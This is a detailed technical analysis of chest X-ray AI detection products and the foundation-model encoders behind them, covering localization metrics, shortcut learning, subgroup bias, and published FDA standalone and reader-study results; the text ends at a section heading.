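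Researchers usually measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a radiologist draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the software draws one of the same size 50 pixels to the right. They share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the overlap is one third. A common test requires an overlap of at least one half and would count the software's box as an error, although a clinician who looked at the box would probably notice the abnormality. Bhat and colleagues therefore also report a more lenient measure, which uses the distance between the centers of the boxes.

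Developers can also get boxes from a model that has learned only to name findings. They compute a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model's answer and draw a box around the hot spots. In *CLARiTy* (2025), a program keeps a warm area only if it has a hotter core of at least four pixels, then places the box somewhere between the edge of the core and the edge of the warm area. For each finding, the researchers tried 15,390 combinations of settings on a separate set of images where the finding's location was known, and used the best combination unchanged in the final test. Choosing settings on the test images would have made the result look better than it should.

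Finally, the developer sets the operating point. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a standard rule that picks the threshold with the largest difference between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For the ten invented X-rays in the first section, the difference is 50 percentage points at a threshold of 70, 58 at 50 and 67 at 30, so the rule would choose 30. The rule weights the missed-case rate and the false-alarm rate equally, which is convenient for research but hard to defend for a collapsed lung. A manufacturer can choose a different balance for each finding.

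DeepHealth has disclosed very little about these choices. Its announcement, as Imaging Technology News reproduces it, omits the number and origin of the training images, the encoder type, the loss function, the image resolution, the detection head's design and the thresholds. It also does not specify whether pretraining used reports or labels, or whether the developers froze or fine-tuned the encoder.

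### Published models

Researchers have disclosed far more about their own models, and their experiments are the best public guide to what pretraining can do. Four of these models recur in the comparisons below.

| Model | Material for pretraining | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | Several chest X-ray datasets with expert labels | Learning from labels |
| RAD-DINO | 838,000 chest X-rays | Self-distillation |
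| RayDINO | 840,000 chest X-rays | Self-distillation |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million images and captions from scientific articles | Contrastive learning |

Ark+, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, shows that a foundation model can also learn from labels. Jianming Liang of Arizona State University told ASU News, in *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025), that training without labels discards "the most valuable information from the datasets". Combining labeled datasets is difficult because hospitals label different findings and define them differently. The developers of Ark+ get around this by training one model on many datasets in turn, so that it accumulates knowledge from each. *Foundation Ark* (2023) described an earlier version.

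The developers of RAD-DINO argue nearly the opposite, that images alone are enough. They compared frozen encoders on a Vietnamese dataset, training a simple classifier on 1,500 X-rays and testing it on 3,000. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged X-rays that really show the finding, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Across seven findings, RAD-DINO scored 52.8%, BiomedCLIP 35.9% and a general model for photographs about 24%.

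The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from those figures. A model named MRM, which was trained on X-rays and reports and was also trained to fill in hidden parts of images, reached 51.3%. When the researchers trained RAD-DINO on about as many images as MRM had used, the two performed about equally well. Leaving out the reports therefore did no harm, but much of RAD-DINO's lead over other models may come from training it to fill in hidden parts of images and from using more images.

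*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison of eight encoders tested at Emory University, supports both approaches. It ranked Ark+ and RAD-DINO among the best.

### Does pretraining reduce the number of labels needed?

Pretraining on chest X-rays probably helps a model recognize that a finding is present. Li and colleagues used 4,758 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, and trained on about 3,000 at a time. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.964 with a frozen Ark+ encoder and 0.915 with RAD-DINO. A conventional network trained from scratch reached about 0.89. Two encoders pretrained only on general images reached 0.87, so the kind of pretraining matters. The experiment was repeated so few times that only Ark+, after fine-tuning, beat the conventional network by a statistically significant margin.

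In a more extreme case, Moutakanni and colleagues used RayDINO, with only 481 training examples, to estimate spinal curvature from a type of X-ray absent from its pretraining. The estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the true angles, compared with 0.675 for the best competing model, an early version of Ark.

Pretraining helps much less with showing where a finding is. Li and colleagues also had the models outline each pneumothorax, and scored the outlines from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.219 to 0.433 with frozen encoders. Fine-tuning raised the best score to 0.476, but the conventional network, with no pretraining, scored 0.478. The best pretrained model and the conventional network both scored 0.961 on the heart, which has a large, obvious outline.

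Pérez-García and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own model, RAD-DINO. On a different set of pneumothorax images, RAD-DINO with its best head scored 0.658, and a conventional network trained for the task scored 0.735. They had frozen RAD-DINO, so fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap. RayDINO scored 0.637 in its developers' test, higher than every other model tested, but those models were all pretrained too.

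A company that wants its detector to draw boxes around findings should therefore expect to pay for many expert annotations, even if it owns an excellent encoder. Pretraining may save money on each new finding, since the developer can reuse the encoder and some of the head. But these experiments provide clearer evidence that pretraining speeds up early training than that it improves the final detector.

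### Rare findings

Labeled examples are scarcest for rare diseases, so pretraining without labels should help most with them. RayDINO's results fit that expectation. Moutakanni and colleagues divided 26 findings into three groups by how often they occurred in the training data, and compared RayDINO's average precision with that of the best competing model in each group.

| Frequency of the finding | RayDINO | Best rival |
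|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.235 | 0.205 |
| Below 1% | 0.227 | 0.161 |

The model's lead grows from less than one percentage point for common findings to nearly seven for rare ones. Its lead is even larger for detecting badly placed tubes and catheters, where it scored 0.486 and the best competing model scored 0.171.

Random guessing would score below 0.01 for findings this rare, so a score of 0.227 shows that the model has learned a good deal. But averaged over all levels of sensitivity, more than three of every four X-rays it flagged would be false alarms. RayDINO also has 307 million parameters, over three times as many as the largest rival encoder in the comparison, so some of its lead may come from its size rather than how it was trained.

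### Small findings

Small findings pose a different problem, because the encoder may lose them before its output reaches the head. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public dataset in which the typical box around a nodule measured 45 by 45 pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 image, or 0.19% of the area. If a developer shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, as many do to save computing time, the nodule is about 10 pixels wide and fits inside a single patch.

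Muthyala and colleagues tested five frozen encoders on real nodules, masses and calcium deposits. Classifiers that used only the vector for the whole image did much worse on small lesions than on large ones. With RAD-DINO, for example, the AUC was 0.854 for the larger half of the nodules and 0.611 for the smaller half, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Averaging all the patch vectors didn't solve the problem, because a nodule that affects only one or two of the hundreds of patches barely changes the average.

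The patch vectors still contained the information. When the researchers used only the patch vectors at the lesion, every encoder reached an AUC of at least 0.899 for every type of lesion, and the difference between small and large lesions almost disappeared. But the researchers had supplied each lesion's location, which a detector has to find on its own. The result shows that a good detection head could find small nodules with these encoders, but not that any existing head can.

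One remedy is to give the head both the patch vectors and the vector for the whole image. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) does this, and Muthyala and colleagues report that it improved classification over methods that use only the whole-image vector.

Using larger images also helps, up to a point. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets, starting from three kinds of pretraining on general images. One was DINOv3, a newer version of the method behind RAD-DINO. At 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over its predecessor, DINOv2. At 512 pixels, it did better on all six adult datasets, with an AUC of 0.825 against 0.812 on the largest. Larger images helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a sharp edge, and barely changed the results for findings in large structures.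 Images of 1,024 pixels rarely improved the results further and took far more computing time.

A model can also identify a small pneumothorax for the wrong reason. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by draining the air through a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In the data of Li and colleagues, 77% of the patients with the smallest pneumothoraces had such a tube, compared with 11% of the patients without a pneumothorax. With a tube present, the best frozen encoders recognized about 96% of these small pneumothoraces. Without one, none of the eight encoders did better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the best result to 72%.

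This shortcut fails when a clinician most needs help. Patients with a chest tube have already been diagnosed, but a patient without one may have a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed. A high overall AUC can hide the failure, and a better encoder doesn't necessarily prevent it. RAD-DINO recognizes chest tubes much better than its rivals, with an average precision of 90.8% against 58.2% for the next best, so a careless developer could use it to build a detector that relies on tubes instead of signs of a collapsed lung.

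### Tests of complete detectors

In most of these experiments, the models don't draw boxes. Bhat and colleagues, whose work Siemens Healthineers funded, did compare complete detectors, for four findings: consolidation, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The test set for each finding contained 331 to 412 X-rays.

They built two foundation models for detection. They trained the first on boxes drawn around diseases and around the heart and lungs. They trained the second on chest X-rays and mammograms, and it stores a typical visual example of each finding, which it uses to search for that finding. They compared both models with an existing commercial product.

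| Detector | AUC for the whole image | Sensitivity at one false box per two images | Average precision of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 0.962 | 95.4% | Not given |
| Diseases and anatomy | 0.972 | 91.0% | 0.359 |
| Stored examples | 0.954 | 92.7% | 0.567 |

The model that was best at detecting whether an X-ray showed a finding was the worst at placing a box around it. For consolidation, it had the highest AUC (0.943) but located only 74% of cases, compared with 90% for the commercial product. Choosing a detector by AUC alone would therefore mean choosing the wrong one for marking locations.

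The commercial product, which led in sensitivity, uses an older type of network for both the encoder and the head, but its developers had pretrained it on 100 million images. Its lead is therefore not evidence in favor of the older route. Extensive pretraining with a well-tested head can evidently compete with newer designs.

In the same experiment, when the researchers simply merged their datasets, sensitivity for pneumothorax dropped to 18%. Each dataset had boxes for only some of the findings, so the merged data contained many unmarked abnormalities. They got around this by training a separate model on each dataset and using it to fill in the missing boxes in the others.

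The study's four findings don't include nodules or abnormalities of the mediastinum, both of which Chest XRay marks.

### New hospitals

Images from another hospital are taken with different machines, of different patients, and under different working practices. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that the usual way of testing misses these differences, because researchers split one hospital's patients into a training group and a test group that share the same scanners and labeling methods.

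In a harder test, Moutakanni and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of RayDINO with labels from one of two US hospitals, then tested them on 40,967 X-rays from Brazil. The AUC was 0.783 with labels from the first hospital and 0.789 with labels from the second, compared with 0.758 and 0.767 for the best rivals. RayDINO led in Brazil even though it had scored slightly below one rival at the first hospital itself, a difference that was not statistically significant.

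RayDINO's lead is real but small compared with its own drop in accuracy between the two countries. Its AUC was 0.883 at that first US hospital and ten points lower in Brazil. Some of the drop may reflect differences in how the two countries labeled their images or in how sick the patients were. Still, a hospital that expected the original accuracy would have seen worse results.

In a similar test, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on two other American collections. DINOv3 kept its advantage at 512 pixels. This is encouraging evidence for the choice of pretraining, but weaker evidence of how accurate a finished product would be elsewhere.

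Some developers prefer to train on X-rays from local patients. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes version 5 of Inspectra CXR, a Thai system trained on 874,858 X-rays from one Bangkok hospital. Its developers say local adaptation is central to accuracy on Thai patients. If they are right, broad pretraining cannot replace local data, although a foundation model could reduce the effort of local training.

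### Unequal performance between groups of patients

A detector can be accurate on average and still miss more disease in women than in men, or in one ethnic group than in another. Foundation models can make this problem more widespread, because a flaw in one encoder can affect every product built on it.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), an early study, examined an encoder trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. Its owner offered access only through an online interface that took in images and returned vectors. The researchers compared the encoder with a conventional network that they could train in full. With only the interface, a developer who finds that the vectors work poorly for one group can adjust the classifier but can't retrain the encoder.

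Encoders record characteristics of the patient, such as sex. Pérez-García and colleagues took about 60,000 X-rays without any findings and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's sex from the vectors. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time with RAD-DINO's vectors, compared with 86.0% for BiomedCLIP and 75.1% for another model that had learned from reports. RAD-DINO's vectors also contained more information about age and body weight than the other models' vectors did.

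Whether this is a danger depends on how the next stage uses it. Radiologists take age and sex into account too, since the same shadow can mean different things in a patient of 25 and one of 75. But a classifier could use sex or age as a shortcut, as others used the chest tube. Pérez-García and colleagues checked how well RAD-DINO outlined structures and drafted reports for different groups, and found no sign that it was less fair than the other encoders.

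The evidence on RayDINO is more mixed. Moutakanni and colleagues trained classifiers on patients of one sex and tested them on each sex in turn. RayDINO had a statistically significant gap between the sexes in all four comparisons, while one of the two other models had a significant gap in three and the other in two. RayDINO was the least fair of the three by that measure, but it was also the most accurate for both sexes. Its AUC for the worse-off group was just under one percentage point higher than the other models' AUC for the better-off group.

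The second comparison seems more important for an individual patient, because a woman gains nothing from a model that is equally poor for everyone. The gap still matters to whoever maintains the model, since it suggests that the results for women or men could be better.

RayDINO's developers propose limiting bias by pretraining without labels, freezing the encoder and training only a very small classifier for each task. Human labels can carry the prejudices of the people who wrote them, and this approach confines their influence to a small part of the system that auditors can examine more easily. The argument is reasonable for labels, but it doesn't address bias in the choice of images, and RayDINO was trained only on images from patients in the United States and Spain. The larger gap between the sexes also shows that removing labels from pretraining isn't enough.

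Results were better for age. The researchers trained on one age group at a time (young, middle-aged or older), using the same number of patients from each, and tested on all three. RayDINO matched or beat its strongest rival in all nine combinations of training and test group, with an average AUC about 0.008 higher. This is a modest improvement for every group, but it is little evidence of whether the differences between groups became smaller.

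Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant benefit from either DINOv3 or larger images in a dataset of 9,125 X-rays of children under ten, although both helped in adults.

### Why one model's results don't carry over to another

The experiments give several reasons not to use the best figures from RAD-DINO or Ark+ as a rough estimate for other chest X-ray foundation models, including DeepHealth's. Whether DINOv2 or DINOv3 did better depended on image size. The ranking of Bhat and colleagues' detectors depended on whether they were tested on identifying findings or locating them. Model size is also a poor guide to performance, since Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that a frozen DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion adjustable settings did worse than fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million.

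Even scores from the same image collection may not be comparable. Li and colleagues' best outlining score on a public pneumothorax collection was 0.478, and RayDINO's was 0.637. But Li and colleagues scored only X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, while the collection as used for RayDINO was nearly 78% healthy, so the difference in scores doesn't show which model draws better outlines.

Likewise, when two products have the same encoder, as DeepHealth's European and American versions do, test results for one would be good evidence about the other only if the detection head and the thresholds were the same too.

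## Tests of the software without a human reader

A manufacturer can test detection software without a human reader by running it on thousands of stored X-rays and comparing its marks with a reference standard. Once the reference standard exists, this standalone test takes little of clinicians' time, so it can be large. No results are public for the September 2026 version, so the closest available figures are for ChestView US.

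### Results for ChestView US

Gleamer ran ChestView US on 3,884 cases. The FDA summary gives these AUCs:

| Category | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.930 | 0.921–0.938 |
| Mediastinum or hila | 0.922 | 0.910–0.934 |
| Consolidation | 0.952 | 0.947–0.957 |
| Pleural space | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |

The intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUC for each sample. The middle 95% of these AUCs form the interval. It shows how much the result could vary by chance with other cases of the same kind, but not how much it would change with different kinds of cases.

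Gleamer also reported accuracy at both thresholds, the lower one for dotted boxes and the upper one for solid boxes. The 95% intervals are in parentheses:

| Category | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Lower | 82.9% (80.1–86.0) | 95.6% (94.8–96.3) |
| Nodule | Upper | 48.2% (45.5–51.8) | 99.4% (99.0–99.6) |
| Mediastinum or hila | Lower | 79.3% (73.9–83.2) | 97.5% (97.1–98.0) |
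| Mediastinum or hila | Upper | 53.5% (47.5–59.2) | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) |
| Consolidation | Lower | 85.3% (82.2–87.9) | 94.6% (93.8–95.2) |
| Consolidation | Upper | 61.0% (58.3–64.3) | 98.5% (98.1–98.9) |
| Pleural space | Lower | 89.2% (87.0–91.1) | 96.5% (95.8–97.1) |
| Pleural space | Upper | 87.0% (85.0–89.6) | 97.5% (97.0–98.1) |

These are good results for the software working alone, but the effect of the upper threshold varies greatly by category. Nearly every pleural abnormality that ChestView US found also passed the upper threshold, whereas only 48.2 of every 82.9 nodules it found did. A radiologist who routinely ignored dotted boxes, which mark findings below that threshold, would dismiss about four in ten of the nodules the software found and almost none of the pleural abnormalities.

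Gleamer described the cases as "representative of the intended use population" but did not publish how many had each finding. The intervals allow a rough estimate. If testers measure a sensitivity p on n abnormal cases, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. Solving for n with the mediastinal figures gives about 290 abnormal cases at the lower threshold and 280 at the upper, which agree well. The same calculation for nodules is less tidy and gives somewhere between 600 and 1,000, or 16–25% of the test set. That would be a lot of nodules even among patients with symptoms, so Gleamer probably included extra abnormal cases. Testers often do this, because a sensitivity measured on a handful of nodules would be nearly worthless.

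### From percentages to patients

If a hospital ran ChestView US on 1,000 chest X-ray examinations and 50 of them showed a nodule, the software at its lower threshold would mark about 41 of the 50 (82.9%) and miss 9. It would also falsely mark about 42 of the other 950 (4.4%). A marked examination would therefore have only about an even chance of showing a nodule, although the specificity is above 95%.

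In general, the share of marked examinations that really show the finding is

s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence, meaning the share of all examinations that show the finding. The result depends heavily on p. The table repeats the calculation for a hospital where only 10 of the 1,000 examinations show a nodule.

| Examinations with a nodule | Threshold | Nodules marked | Nodules missed | False alarms | Share of marks that are right |
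|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Lower | 41 | 9 | 42 | 50% |
| 50 | Upper | 24 | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| 10 | Lower | 8 | 2 | 44 | 16% |
| 10 | Upper | 5 | 5 | 6 | 45% |

The two hospitals get nearly the same number of false alarms, because nearly all the X-rays at both lack a nodule, but the second gets 80% fewer correct marks. A radiologist there could reasonably complain that the software is usually wrong, while a colleague at the first hospital finds the same software useful.

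Subtracting the upper-threshold rows from the lower-threshold ones shows how often a dotted box would be right. At the first hospital, about 53 examinations would have dotted nodule boxes but no solid one, and 17 of those, or roughly one in three, would show a nodule. At the second hospital, one in twelve such examinations would show a nodule. A solid box would be right four times in five at the first hospital and slightly less than half the time at the second.

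At the first hospital, the chance that a patient has a visible nodule falls from 5% to about 0.9% if the software draws no nodule box. But the 9 missed nodules that make up this remainder may well be the small or half-hidden ones that the radiologist is also likely to overlook.

Allowing for chance, the 42 false alarms could be anywhere from 35 to 49, based on Gleamer's interval for specificity. A larger uncertainty is whether the percentages would hold at another hospital. They would not if its nodules were fainter than those in the test, or if more of its patients had old scars that look like nodules.

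Gleamer scored whole examinations in this test, and the summary has no standalone figures for whether the boxes were in the right place. The software could therefore have missed some of the 41 "marked" nodules and put a box elsewhere on the X-ray, though probably only a few, since it seldom marks X-rays that have no nodule.

### False alarms over four categories

A clinician sees the marks for all four categories together, so the false alarms add up. An X-ray with none of the four findings stays free of boxes only if the software avoids a false alarm in every category. If errors in the four categories were independent, the chance of that at the lower threshold would be

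0.956 × 0.975 × 0.946 × 0.965 ≈ 0.851

and about 15% of these X-rays would carry at least one box. The same calculation with the upper thresholds gives about 5% with at least one solid box.

The assumption that false alarms are independent is probably wrong, because the software bases all four scores on the same image. A patient who has turned or failed to breathe in deeply may look abnormal in more than one way, and the software could draw both a nodule box and a consolidation box around a single vague shadow. False alarms would then fall on fewer X-rays, with more boxes on each.

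The share of X-rays with at least one false box must be between 5.4% and 15.8%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. The lower limit is the rate for consolidation, the highest of the four single rates, and would apply if every X-ray with a false box had a false consolidation box. If no X-ray had false boxes from two categories, the share would be the sum of the four rates, 15.8%. The 15% figure is therefore close to the worst case for these specificities.

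Some evidence suggests that errors cluster on difficult images. Gleamer's *efficacy of a deep learning based software for chest x ray analysis* summarizes an emergency department study of ChestView in which specificity and accuracy were significantly lower on X-rays taken at the bedside. Gleamer lists this among the results for human readers, but the most likely reason is that bedside images are worse, which should make them harder for software to read too.

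The estimate of 15% may be too high for another reason. Gleamer's specificity for consolidation, for instance, covers every X-ray in the test without consolidation, and many of those presumably showed something else. Fluid around the lung can look like consolidation, so some false alarms probably fell on patients who were ill anyway. X-rays with none of the four findings may produce fewer false alarms. Nobody outside the company can calculate the real figure without the raw results, but a hospital could check by counting the boxes the software draws on a few hundred of its own normal X-rays.

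### Results for two competitors

Qure.ai's qXR-Detect is a useful comparison because the FDA cleared it under the same regulation. The summary the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter gives two scores for each of the software's six categories.

| Category | AUC | Localization score (wAFROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.893 (0.879–0.907) | 0.831 (0.816–0.846) |
| Pleura | 0.950 (0.940–0.960) | 0.890 (0.875–0.905) |
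| Mediastinum, hila and heart | 0.891 (0.875–0.907) | 0.867 (0.850–0.883) |
| Bone | 0.879 (0.854–0.905) | 0.821 (0.789–0.852) |
| Hardware | 0.958 (0.950–0.966) | 0.771 (0.759–0.782) |
| Other | 0.915 (0.895–0.935) | 0.871 (0.845–0.897) |

The second score gives credit only for a mark in the right place. It is roughly the chance that a correct mark on an abnormality scores higher than the highest-scoring mark on an X-ray with no abnormalities. Weights stop an X-ray with ten abnormalities from counting ten times as much as an X-ray with one.

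Hardware, such as pacemakers and tubes, has the highest AUC of the six categories and the lowest localization score. qXR-Detect evidently recognizes that a patient has some device in the chest much more reliably than it marks each one. Bhat and colleagues' detectors showed a similar gap between recognition and localization, which is a good reason to want scores for both. For ChestView US, only the recognition scores from the standalone test are public.

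The test results in the FDA summary are for a version of qXR-Detect that uses a convolutional neural network, an older type of network. Qure.ai may later replace it with a vision transformer if a better encoder becomes available, but Innolitics mistakenly described that change as already made. The use of the older network weakens the case that qXR-Detect reached the market on a foundation model before DeepHealth's Chest XRay did.

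AZmed, a French company, has used the name AZchest for several chest X-ray products. Hall (2025) reported the company's figures for the first of them in *FDA Clears AZchest AI Software for New CXR Applications*. The nodule detector had a sensitivity of 88.47% and a specificity of 82.94%. The triage software had an AUC of 98.57% and a sensitivity of 93.79% for pneumothorax, and an AUC of 98.3% and a sensitivity of 91.34% for pleural effusion. The nodule detector is probably Rayvolve LN, which the FDA (2025) cleared on March 26, 2025, since Innolitics lists the same sensitivity for that device.

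On August 28, 2026, the FDA cleared Rayvolve AZchest, a newer product that detects and characterizes findings as a second reader for radiologists. AZmed's results for it (FDA, 2026) are more detailed than Gleamer's in several ways.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity per image | Specificity per image | Sensitivity per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.966 | 95.4% | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.940 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
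| Consolidation | 0.964 | 95.0% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Enlarged heart relative to chest width | 0.976 | 97.0% | 87.9% | 97.0% |

AZmed stated how many images with and without each finding it used, but some of its figures are inconsistent. The text gives a total of 1,981 images for consolidation, but the 998 with it and 993 without it add up to 1,991. The AUC for effusion is 0.9397 in one place and 0.9411 in another. These discrepancies are too small to change any conclusion.

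### Why the figures don't rank the products

The AUCs in the tables come from different tests, so they don't show which product is best. For example, AZmed's AUC for pleural effusion was 0.983 in 2025 and 0.940 in 2026. AZmed is unlikely to have made its software clearly worse at finding fluid and then asked the FDA to clear it. The two products do different jobs and may contain different models, but harder test images are at least as good an explanation for the lower AUC.

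The nodule figures can't be compared directly either, because the two companies chose their own thresholds and their own X-rays. Among the 1,000 examinations with 50 nodules, AZmed's percentages would mean 44 nodules found and 162 false alarms, against 41 and 42 for ChestView US. That is three more nodules found, with 120 more false alarms. If AZmed's nodule-free X-rays were full of scars and overlapping ribs while Gleamer's were mostly clean, the difference in specificity could come entirely from the images.

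The published details of the tests differ in almost every respect:

| Software | Test cases | Share with the finding | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestView US | 3,884 cases, source unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| qXR-Detect | Number unpublished; mostly from 40 US states | Unpublished | Three annotators; one outline makes a case positive |
| Rayvolve AZchest | About 2,000 to 2,400 images per finding | 47–50% | Unpublished |

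Imagen's Chest-CAD, the predicate for qXR-Detect, went through a standalone test of 20,000 cases from 12 US hospitals and other centers, according to Innolitics. Innolitics' *DeepTek CXR Analyzer v1.0* describes a test of another detector on 3,000 scans, with an overall AUC of 0.974. Two thirds of those scans came from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. The developer kept them out of training, but a widely used research collection still represents the patients of an ordinary hospital poorly.

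A test set in which half the images show a disease can measure sensitivity and specificity, but it overstates how often the software's flags would be correct where the disease is less common. In AZmed's test, Rayvolve AZchest flagged about 1,008 images for pneumothorax, and 898 of them showed one. In a hospital where 10 of every 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 10 correct flags and 103 false ones per 1,000 patients.

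The choice of healthy cases matters as much as their number. A clear chest in a 25-year-old is easy to leave unmarked, but one with an old fracture, a large heart and a tuberculosis scar gives the software many more chances to go wrong, even if it contains none of the findings under test. The patient's position also matters. AZmed's product covers pneumothorax, effusion and heart size only in patients who are upright or partly upright, so its test probably left out images of patients lying down, on which air and fluid are hardest to see. The stated use of ChestView US has no such restriction.

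The reference standard may have made qXR-Detect look worse than it is. Three people outlined abnormalities, and Qure.ai counted an X-ray as positive for a category if any one of them had outlined something in it. Suppose each person wrongly outlined something on 5% of normal X-rays, independently of the others. About 14% of normal X-rays would then be labeled abnormal, compared with fewer than 1% if two of the three had to agree. Software that correctly left those X-rays unmarked would be marked wrong.

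Gleamer's summary does not state who decided the correct answers for the 3,884 cases or whether they had CT scans to check against. In the emergency department study of ChestView, two experienced radiologists agreed on the answers using all the available clinical and imaging information, which is a much stricter standard. If Gleamer used a weaker standard for the FDA test, the 82.9% for nodules is probably too high, because the people deciding the answers would have missed some of the same nodules as the software.

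A fair comparison has to run the products on the same cases with the same reference standard.

### What an average can hide

The most frustrating feature of the published results for ChestView US is the single score for pneumothorax and pleural effusion together.

Gleamer hasn't published the real counts, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the test included 800 patients with a pleural abnormality, of whom 700 had fluid (an effusion) and 100 had air (a collapsed lung). Finding 89.2% of the 800 means finding about 714. Those could be 644 effusions (92%) and only 70 collapsed lungs (70%), or 616 effusions (88%) and 98 collapsed lungs (98%). The difference would matter a great deal to a hospital buying the product mainly for emergencies.

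Patients who have both air and fluid make the problem slightly worse. If the software marks the fluid but misses the air, it has still flagged a pleural space abnormality, so a test that scores each examination as a whole counts that as a success.

AZmed reported results for pneumothorax and effusion separately, and Rayvolve AZchest missed fewer pneumothoraces than effusions in its test. But a separate figure for pneumothorax doesn't show how well the software detects the condition in patients without a chest tube. Li and colleagues found that encoders recognized small pneumothoraces mostly when the patient already had a tube. Neither Gleamer nor AZmed published separate results for patients with and without tubes.

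An average can hide poor results for a group of patients in the same way. If 80% of the nodules in Gleamer's test were in patients who could stand, and ChestView US found 88% of those, it could have found 62.5% of the nodules in patients lying down and still scored 82.9% overall. The special controls require test cases from important subgroups, so Gleamer may well have given the FDA separate results, but the public summary contains none for age, sex, ethnicity, X-ray machine or position.

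Qure.ai published a little more. About half the patients in its test were men and half were women, and their ages ranged from 22 to over 85. These figures don't show how well the software did for each group, and its performance could differ greatly between men and women even if the test included equal numbers of both.

It is also unclear how Gleamer counted any examinations that ChestView US rejected as "OUT OF SCOPE". Excluding them would raise the measured accuracy, even though those patients would still need a reading in a hospital. The summary also does not explain which images Gleamer used to choose the two thresholds. Choosing them on the 3,884 test cases would have raised the published sensitivities and specificities, but not the AUCs.

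Better reporting could fix all of these problems, but not the most basic limit of a standalone test, which is that software affects a patient only through a clinician's response to it. A correct box does no good if the radiologist dismisses the finding as a rib, and a false box does little harm if the radiologist immediately recognizes a nipple shadow. The 9 missed nodules may matter less than they seem to if the radiologist would have found most of them anyway, or more if the absence of boxes leads the radiologist to stop looking.

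## Studies of clinicians reading with and without the software

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same X-rays with and without the software, and testers compare both sets of answers with a reference standard. No reader study of the September 2026 version is public, so the closest evidence is about ChestView US.

### The ChestView US study

Gleamer had radiologists and emergency medicine physicians each read the same 240 cases twice, once with the boxes and once without, a design called fully crossed. Readers decided whether each case showed any of the findings that ChestView US covers and gave a confidence score. A panel of US board-certified radiologists had already assessed which findings were present, according to the FDA summary.

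In a crossed study, the same readers read the same cases with and without the software, so reader skill and case difficulty are the same on both sides of the comparison. If one group of readers used the software and another did not, one group might by chance contain better readers.

Readers who see the same case twice may remember it. Gleamer therefore left at least a month between the two sessions, which was probably long enough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), some radiologists read the same chest X-rays repeatedly, at least two weeks apart. Their assessments moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

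The FDA summary does not state whether Gleamer's readers had the boxes in the first session, the second, or a mixture. If everyone had them in the second, practice with the test could explain some of the improvement.

The table shows how much the readers' AUC rose with the software, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Category | Emergency physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.136 (0.107–0.170) | 0.038 (0.026–0.052) |
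| Mediastinum or hila | 0.158 (0.140–0.178) | 0.057 (0.039–0.077) |
| Consolidation | 0.099 (0.083–0.116) | 0.059 (0.038–0.079) |
| Pleural space | 0.127 (0.078–0.180) | 0.034 (0.019–0.049) |

All eight intervals lie above zero, and in every category the whole interval for emergency physicians is above the one for radiologists. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gains or the difference between the two specialties.

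### What a gain of 0.038 means

A gain of 0.038 means that in 1,000 random pairs of X-rays, each with one image that shows a nodule and one that does not, the radiologists would give the image with the nodule the higher confidence score in 38 more pairs.

The significance of this improvement depends on the radiologists' AUC without the software. If it was 0.80, they ranked 200 of every 1,000 pairs wrongly, and the software corrected about a fifth of those errors. If it was 0.95, they ranked only 50 wrongly, and the software corrected about three quarters. The summary shows the readers' ROC curves but does not give their AUCs.

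The gain in AUC is also not a count of extra nodules found. Suppose a radiologist orders a CT scan whenever her confidence score is above 50. She gives a faint nodule 60 and a harmless scar in another patient 70. If she raises the nodule's score to 90 after seeing a box around it, her AUC improves because the nodule now ranks above the scar, but both patients would have had a scan anyway. If the box had instead led her to raise a nodule from 40 to 60 while a healthy patient stayed at 30, their order would not have changed, but the patient with the nodule would now get a scan.

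A hospital would learn more from the readers' sensitivity and specificity with and without the boxes. Gleamer measured both, for whole cases and for individual regions, but the public summary omits the results. It also omits the number of readers, which matters because a gain averaged over three radiologists is much weaker evidence about radiologists in general than one averaged over thirty. The summary doesn't give the share of cases with each finding, the reading time, or whether the readers knew the patients' symptoms.

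### Why emergency physicians gained more

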